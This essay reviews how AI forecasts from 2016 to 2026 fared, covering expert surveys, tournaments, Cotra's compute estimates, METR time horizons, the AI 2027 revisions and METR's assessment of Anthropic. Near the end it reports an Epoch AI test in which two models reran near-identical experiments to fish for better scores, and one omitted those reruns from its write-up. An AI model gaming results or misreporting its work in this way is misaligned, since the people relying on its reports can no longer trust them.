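AI Impacts, which cleaned up the database of old AI predictions, has run the largest surveys, inviting researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The number jumped in 2023 because AI Impacts invited authors from six venues instead of two.

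The main survey question is when researchers expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts asked respondents to judge when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines, and to ignore work such as jury service, for which being human is a qualification.

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half estimated how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined the 2023 answers by fitting a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaging the curves year by year. If one researcher's curve is at 80% for 2050 and another's is at 10%, the average for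 that year is 45%. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The headline date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on more venues, but this seems to have made little difference to the date.

Estimates for particular tasks changed much less. Both surveys covered the same 32 tasks, and on average respondents in 2023 expected AI to be able to do them only one year earlier than respondents in 2022 had. They expected 11 of the tasks to take longer than the 2022 respondents had. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' views of AI in general far more than their views of individual tasks.

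### The same question, seventy years apart

AI Impacts instead asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it called full automation of labour. The headline date was 2116, almost seventy years after the date for HLMI.

The gap makes little sense, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. AI Impacts asked both groups to consider only what would be feasible, so the time businesses would take to buy the machines doesn't explain the extra decades. It also assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions.

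The difference must therefore come from how AI Impacts asked the questions, but Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. People asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought machines would take over last. After picturing a robot surgeon, someone may think "all occupations" sounds harder than "every task", which brings no particular job to mind. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or ignored the instruction about adoption. Also, only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

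The form of the answer matters too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw replies:

| Question in 2023 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How many years until HLMI is 50% likely? | 20 years |
| How likely is HLMI within 20 years? | 30% |
| How likely is HLMI within 40 years? | 50% |
| How many years until full automation of labour is 50% likely? | 70 years |
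| How likely is full automation of labour within 20 years? | 2% |

Respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing gave a date within twenty years, while those asked how likely HLMI was by a given year didn't reach 50% until forty years out. AI Impacts gives the two forms of the question equal weight because nobody knows which produces more accurate forecasts.

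The forecast also depends on how the answers are averaged. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers, which put the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation at about 784,000 years. Adamczewski instead combined the answers about tasks and occupations and took the median probability for each year, which gave a 50% chance by 2073. He isn't confident that the median is better than the mean, and he would rather report a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even this range hides a lot of disagreement, since a quarter of the experts gave full automation of tasks or occupations less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

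The same researchers, surveyed in the same autumn, produced headline dates of 2047, 2073 and 2116. Adamczewski found that people report 2047 far more often than 2116. Rewording the question can move the experts' estimate by about seventy years, much more than the reported thirteen-year change.

Respondents in 2023 expected that AI would not be able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until 2050, three years after the date by which they expected machines to do everything better than people. They seem to have answered each question separately without checking whether the dates were consistent, although a machine could in principle surpass every mathematician and still fail at a problem that none of them has solved.

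### The 2022 forecasting tournament

AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought specialists together with superforecasters, people selected for their strong records in tournaments on general world events. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The institute also wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

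By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI's scores on tests. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for secondary-school students, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard there in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what actually happened:

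| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise of this kind proves little, since events given a 9% chance should happen 9% of the time if the forecasts are good, but four look much worse. If the four events had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all of them happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the events were closely connected, because all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so it is fairer to count them as one large mistake than as four.

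The participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Anyone who had concluded from the AI questions that technology always arrives earlier than expected would have done even worse on these questions.

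The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on all six of these questions, which made their forecasts more accurate for the climate technologies but less accurate for AI. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

However, the average participant didn't beat either of two simple rules that the institute also scored. One rule assumed nothing would change, and the other, trend extrapolation, continued each measured curve at its current rate. The median of everyone's forecasts did a good deal better than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

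This result is weaker evidence for extrapolating curves than it sounds, because many questions were about rare disasters, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, and a formula is hard to beat on either. On the AI questions, assuming no change would have failed. The result does support Muehlhauser's complaint that old forecasts came without a baseline, since the participants' scores would have looked like skill without the two formulas for comparison.

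The institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but people who did well on the 38 questions were as worried about human extinction as people who did badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a similar result from another survey, in which respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

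### Coding forecasts that failed within months

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the organizers wanted to map the full spread of opinion, which is often hard to see in public arguments about AI.

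One of the panel's first questions was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hardest group in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, years earlier than the median expert had expected.

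The panel got quick feedback on its forecasts, which earlier forecasters of AI had mostly lacked, and the superforecasters may have learned from it. In 2022 they were more sceptical than the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour programming tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expected.

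### A Millennium Prize problem, expected in 2054

The largest error was about mathematical research. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2024 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six are a good test for forecasters because no AI system could have found the solutions in its training data.

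In 2023, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do 39 tasks. Respondents expected solving such a problem to take the longest, at 27 years. They expected machines to prove theorems worth publishing in a top journal within 22 years and to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17.

AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 but published the results only in 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports a median estimate of about 2054 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If this figure is comparable with the earlier one, researchers had moved the date four years later, although a Google DeepMind system had reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024.

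The expert panel thought it could happen sooner. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving such a problem by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Todd reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

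The December 2024 forecast of about 2054 implied a wait of roughly 29 years. The actual wait was about 1.8 years, or about 0.06 of the predicted time. For the 2023 survey, the actual wait was 2.9 years against a predicted 27, a ratio of 0.11. The later survey was less accurate even though its respondents had seen another year of progress. Its forecast was too late by a factor of about sixteen, whereas Leon Dostert's 1954 forecast for machine translation was too early by a factor of about twelve.

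The researchers were also wrong about more than one problem. AI Impacts had asked about long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics and gave the Millennium Prize problems only as an example. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important ones by October 2026.

The panel's 20% is a probability rather than a date, so it can't have a ratio. Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the forecast wasn't absurd. But the 20% covered the whole period up to 2030. If the experts considered the event equally likely in each year, they gave it no more than about a 5% chance of happening by September 2026.

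Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. This is close to the distinction Armstrong and Sotala drew between grind and insight. Forecasters had good reason to think they couldn't predict when someone would have the missing idea, but many seem to have gone further and assumed it would take decades, which doesn't follow. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who predicted in 2025 that AI would do this soon. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

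Survey respondents got the order of the tasks wrong as well as the dates. In 2023 they expected a machine to wire a house ten years before one solved a Millennium Prize problem. In the summer of 2026, DeepMind's best humanoid robot still usually failed to screw in a light bulb. Moravec's paradox had been a poor guide to image recognition, but it would have led respondents to rank wiring a house and solving a Millennium Prize problem correctly. AI researchers had been repeating the paradox for more than thirty years, yet when surveyed about specific tasks, they still ranked mathematics as harder because people find it harder.

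### Todd's two mistakes

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what AI did in the eighteen months to October 2026. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He found he had been too cautious. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less.

Only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and in his view just slightly. He says that anyone who expected what they promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen would have done well. That implies delivery took one to three times as long as promised. The upper end is a larger proportional error than McCarthy's in his chess bet against David Levy, though a year's delay harms plans far less than a decade's.

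He traces his own errors to two habits. One was averaging the old and new rates of progress. AI's scores began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the two. Suppose a measure of ability doubled once a year until 2024 and has doubled twice a year since. Over the next two years, it would double twice at the old rate, a fourfold increase, and four times at the new rate, a sixteenfold increase. A forecaster who averages the two expects three doublings, an eightfold increase, which is half the true figure if the new trend continues and twice the true figure if the old one returns.

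It seems harsh to call this a mistake, because a short burst of progress often does fade. Forecasters who had expected progress in expert systems to fade in 1984 would have been right. The weakness is reporting only the compromise. A forecaster who thinks each trend equally likely would do better to report both results and the chance of each, so that a few more months of data can settle which one to use.

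His other habit was to treat every percentage point in a test score as the same amount of progress. Benchmark scores usually rise slowly while nearly all the questions are too hard, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest remain. The usual way to straighten this curve is to convert each score into odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and take the logarithm. Equal steps in these log-odds then represent roughly equal progress.

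| Change in score | Odds before | Odds after | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2/98 = 0.020 | 4/96 = 0.042 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10/90 = 0.111 | 20/80 = 0.250 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 10/90 = 0.111 | 12/88 = 0.136 | 0.20 |
| 80% to 90% | 80/20 = 4 | 90/10 = 9 | 0.81 |

In log-odds, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as big as going from 10% to 12%. If a system improves from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who adds two points a year will expect 14% five years later, while one who adds 0.71 in log-odds each year will expect about 60%.

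This habit doesn't explain all of Todd's errors. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. His forecast implies a gain of a little over one unit of log-odds a year from 2026 to 2030, but the actual rate in 2026 was about four. Even with a perfect conversion, his forecast would have been years late, because he hadn't expected progress to speed up so much.

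Todd says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Converting the scores is the sounder correction because it would help just as much if progress slowed. Trusting the newest trend has worked for less than a year, while progress stayed fast, and would make his predictions too early if progress slowed.

### Small economic effects and a mistaken sense of speed

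Forecasters did better in some areas. The AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario describes an unusually fast arrival of superhuman AI, collected volunteers' predictions for 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The volunteers expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did, so their accuracy suggests that people who took fast progress seriously could make fairly good forecasts in 2025.

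Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on economic growth and employment at first. Todd had made the same forecast and found no large effect on either by October 2026. Assuming no change would have been just as accurate, so this is not strong evidence of skill, but several prominent people in the industry had predicted larger effects. The expert panel's longer forecasts are not yet due. Its median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while some industry leaders expected overall unemployment of 10% to 20%, according to Wladawsky-Berger.

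Higher test scores do not show how much time a system saves its users. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real jobs on software projects they had worked on for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

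Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and fixing code that was almost right.

After doing the work, the programmers in METR's study still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. On a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they took 119 and thought they had taken about 80. They had no useful feedback because they couldn't compare the same job done both ways. METR could measure the difference only by randomly assigning jobs to be done with or without AI.

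The trial was small, and the programmers knew their projects very well, so AI could help them less. It also tested tools that were soon out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, and their range also included no effect.

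METR thought both figures were probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI, and those were likely to be the tasks where AI helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

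## Timeline models and their authors' revisions, 2020 to 2026

Survey respondents seldom show how they reached a date, so if it turns out wrong, nobody can tell which assumption failed. Since 2020 a few forecasters have published their whole calculation, and some of them grade and revise it every few months. Muehlhauser had found that almost nobody did this with older forecasts.

### Cotra's estimate from the brain

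In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded much of the research on AI safety, estimated when someone could afford to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike Moravec, who had asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain, Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, which is far more than it takes to run it afterwards.

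Ajeya Cotra had no finished system to measure, so she used biology to estimate how much computation one would need. Her lowest estimate was about 10²⁴ operations, which is what a brain does in its first thirty years (10⁹ seconds) if it does about 10¹⁵ a second. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was the computation done by all our ancestors' nervous systems over the whole of evolution. The estimates in between were of how much computation it would take to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size. She gave each estimate a weight, then calculated when that much computation would become affordable as chips got cheaper, algorithms became more efficient and budgets grew.

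Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the training needs a million times more computation than anyone can afford today. Suppose also that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the amount needed every three years, and budgets double every two years. The gap then halves about 1.23 times a year. A million is about 2²⁰, so the gap must halve about 20 times, which takes about 16 years. A tenfold increase in the computation needed would add less than three years.

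Cotra's lowest and highest comparisons differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, equivalent to about 46 years at the same rates. Her median date of about 2050 therefore depended heavily on her judgement of how much weight to give each comparison.

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to AI that could do the rest. She also thought that a simpler kind of training that needed less computation might work, and she had seen language models keep improving as developers made them larger. Her estimate of the brain's computing power contributed little to the change.

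Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, later argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had reached its original median estimate of thirty years by bad reasoning, promoted it over saner views and let it control funding. He asked insiders to prove him wrong. One respondent, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair description of its view in 2020. But he denied that this had much effect on grants for technical research because, he said, people prefer to plan for early arrival, when their work could matter most.

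The same person conceded that Cotra's dates had been too late, mainly because her model left out how much AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, added this effect in a later report. He published the report two months after ChatGPT came out, but someone who worked on it recalled that the basic model was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, so Open Philanthropy had found the omission without needing events to reveal it. Overall, the defender judged that estimates from the brain are the worst way to forecast AI "except all those other approaches that have been tried". That seems fair for 2020, when there was hardly any record of AI systems doing long pieces of work.

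### Extending the time horizon

In March 2025, METR published a record of how long a software task AI models can complete. It timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models released since 2019. For each model, it fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

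Horizons grew roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extend them with a simple formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then and *d* is the doubling time in months. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, would require a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings of *d* months each.

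| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Months from 5 to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 61 | Early 2031 |
| 5.5 months | 4.5 times | 48 | January 2030 |
| 4 months | 8 times | 35 | December 2028 |
| 3.5 months | 11 times | 30 | Mid-2028 |

The choice of doubling time matters a great deal, and METR has revised its estimate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first reported a doubling time of seven months for the whole period and suggested, from only six data points, that progress might have sped up in 2024. A later update put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. Epoch AI found a similar change in several measures of ability around 2024, about when the first reasoning models appeared. But its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers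 are harder to check.

Cotra, who had by then moved to METR, used the method on 14 January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

Cotra gave up her forecast of a 24-hour horizon within seven weeks. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That was short of 24 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was over 100 hours, which would require about three doublings in ten months, or one every 3.3 months.

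The 12-hour figure was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and it had guessed many of the times instead of measuring them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once and four of them reliably. Because the model could do most of the longest tasks, METR could not tell from the test how much further the model's ability extended.

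Cotra also doubted that the measure would mean much for very long tasks. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among five people, because each step depends on the last. A month's work is easier to divide, and projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller jobs that different people do in parallel. She compared them to a hundred-question arithmetic test, which is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. If all long projects could be divided like that, an AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do a 2,000-hour project, or one of any size, without any new ability.

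She doesn't think this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But her objection makes the last column of the table hard to interpret, since the 8.6 doublings may not be equally difficult. One of her colleagues proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its collection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who extrapolates from software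 tasks has to assume that the judgement needed for work like this will improve along with performance on those tasks.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more openly than anyone else. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company month by month. During 2027 the company automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. *AI 2027* included many figures that others could check.

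In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each 2025 figure, they compared the actual change with the change predicted in the scenario, and they concluded that the world was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, which would put the same events between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

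The individual grades varied:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 (72% at the start) | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's revenue, as a yearly rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo got an overall figure of 58% to 66% by averaging the grades over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. They also discovered that the time-horizon curve in one of their best-known graphs didn't match their model's output. Actual horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve but 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model. Because they had published the data, they could find and correct this mistake, which nobody could have done with a forecast such as Simon's.

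### Four revisions in a year

The project forecasts several milestones that readers easily confuse:

- An **Automated Coder** exists when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** exists when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

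The table shows how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland changed their median dates. The November forecast is for a harder milestone than the others.

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

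In December 2025 the project behind *AI 2027* replaced its timeline model. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mostly because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed direction in April. METR had improved its test and measured several new models, and the fast growth in time horizons had continued. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time, from those that take a person three years to those that take one. Nobody could measure this requirement, though METR could measure the doubling time at least roughly. Dividing the requirement by three removes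 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to fix that weakness in their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They admitted that they didn't know which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI.

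An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The starting value is the weakest of the three numbers. METR's second trial had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Raising the starting value from 1.2 to 4, with the other two numbers unchanged, moves the date from 2029 to 2027. The employees' estimates deserve some suspicion because the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed.

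The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for all three.

The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The main cause of the change was an assessment that METR had published five days earlier.

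### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on unreleased models, computation and staffing. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

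Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main published evidence, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For Anthropic's models, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

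According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI are among the redacted parts.

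This leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. In its favour, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR also disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

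Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of the rate of AI progress would imply a much larger effect on researchers. Progress comes from more training computation and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If computation keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, the contribution from algorithms has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5.

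Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If their time and their experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of the researchers' speed, so tripling progress takes researchers who work nine times as fast. Cotra allowed for a speedup of about four to nine times, then raised her estimate to about ten because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

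Squaring also magnifies any error in METR's figure. On the same assumptions, without the final adjustment, progress at 1.4 times the old rate requires researchers to be 3.2 times as fast. The full range, from 1.1 to 2.9, corresponds to researchers being anywhere from 1.4 to 23 times as fast. The published data are therefore equally consistent with a company that has a useful set of tools and with one that is close to automating its own research.

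### Epoch AI's test of invention

A month before METR's assessment, Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a research project alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a new way to improve a language model after its basic training. They compared the results with a method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method or could use the internet. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor.

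OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and part of it fell outside the task. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye credited the model with 15%, which seemed to come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models exaggerated. They reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left them out of its write-up. A company that used such results would have to pay people to check each one.

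Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the human paper but still did not match its score, so carrying out a known idea was evidently hard too.

The test covered a single invention, and AI companies use their models with far more computation than Epoch AI could afford. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. The result is also compatible with METR's estimate, because research can go much faster when people choose the ideas and check the results while AI writes the code and runs the experiments, even if the AI would fail alone. But a Superhuman AI Researcher has to succeed without people, so Epoch AI's result bears more directly on the November forecast than on METR's estimate. The result is a reason to give 2027 less weight than the AI Futures Project does.

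### Good updating or a loose model

Forecasters may be right to revise their estimates four times in a year. The authors named new evidence that had arrived before each of the 2026 revisions, and keeping the forecast at late 2029 despite that evidence would have been stubborn.

Good updating also requires forecasters to make a revision now if they can tell in advance which way it will go. Cotra put "again" in the title of her March essay because she had underestimated AI before, and in January she had already raised her forecast above the trend. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025 and then earlier three times in a row. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so this is only mild evidence that the project adjusts too slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is blunter, describing many of the November changes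 as people "fixing their failure to update previously". He had expected something like METR's result because AI companies had been reporting it for months.

The opposite complaint is that such models can't be proved wrong. Lifland's August forecast gave an 80% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, and few events in the next forty years could refute that forecast. Forecasters can also change the doubling time, the requirement or the weight of each method whenever the result looks implausible.

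But even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, their model gave less than a 4% chance in August that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November, the figure they derive from METR's assessment. If METR is right, the model was badly wrong within three months about the effect that Cotra had left out in 2020. The December revision had reduced that effect, so it would be an overcorrection.

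They then kept the model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining futures, which came from the least likely few per cent of the model's original results, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. They looked for the reason the model had failed but couldn't reach a firm conclusion, so they changed the date by more than a year without knowing which assumption to repair. They based much of the new forecast on simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

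Sarma and colleagues note that no independent group has validated the influential models, and recommend the hostile scrutiny that climate models receive. They also consider the shift of surveys, prediction markets and models towards earlier dates a stronger signal. But agreement between methods is weaker evidence when forecasters rely on the same data. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both used METR's time horizons in early 2026, and both changed their minds in November because of METR's assessment.

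The November forecast will reach its target date sooner than almost any other in this history. It may still be hard to score, because it applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the milestone depends on whether a company would rather give up its human researchers or its AI.

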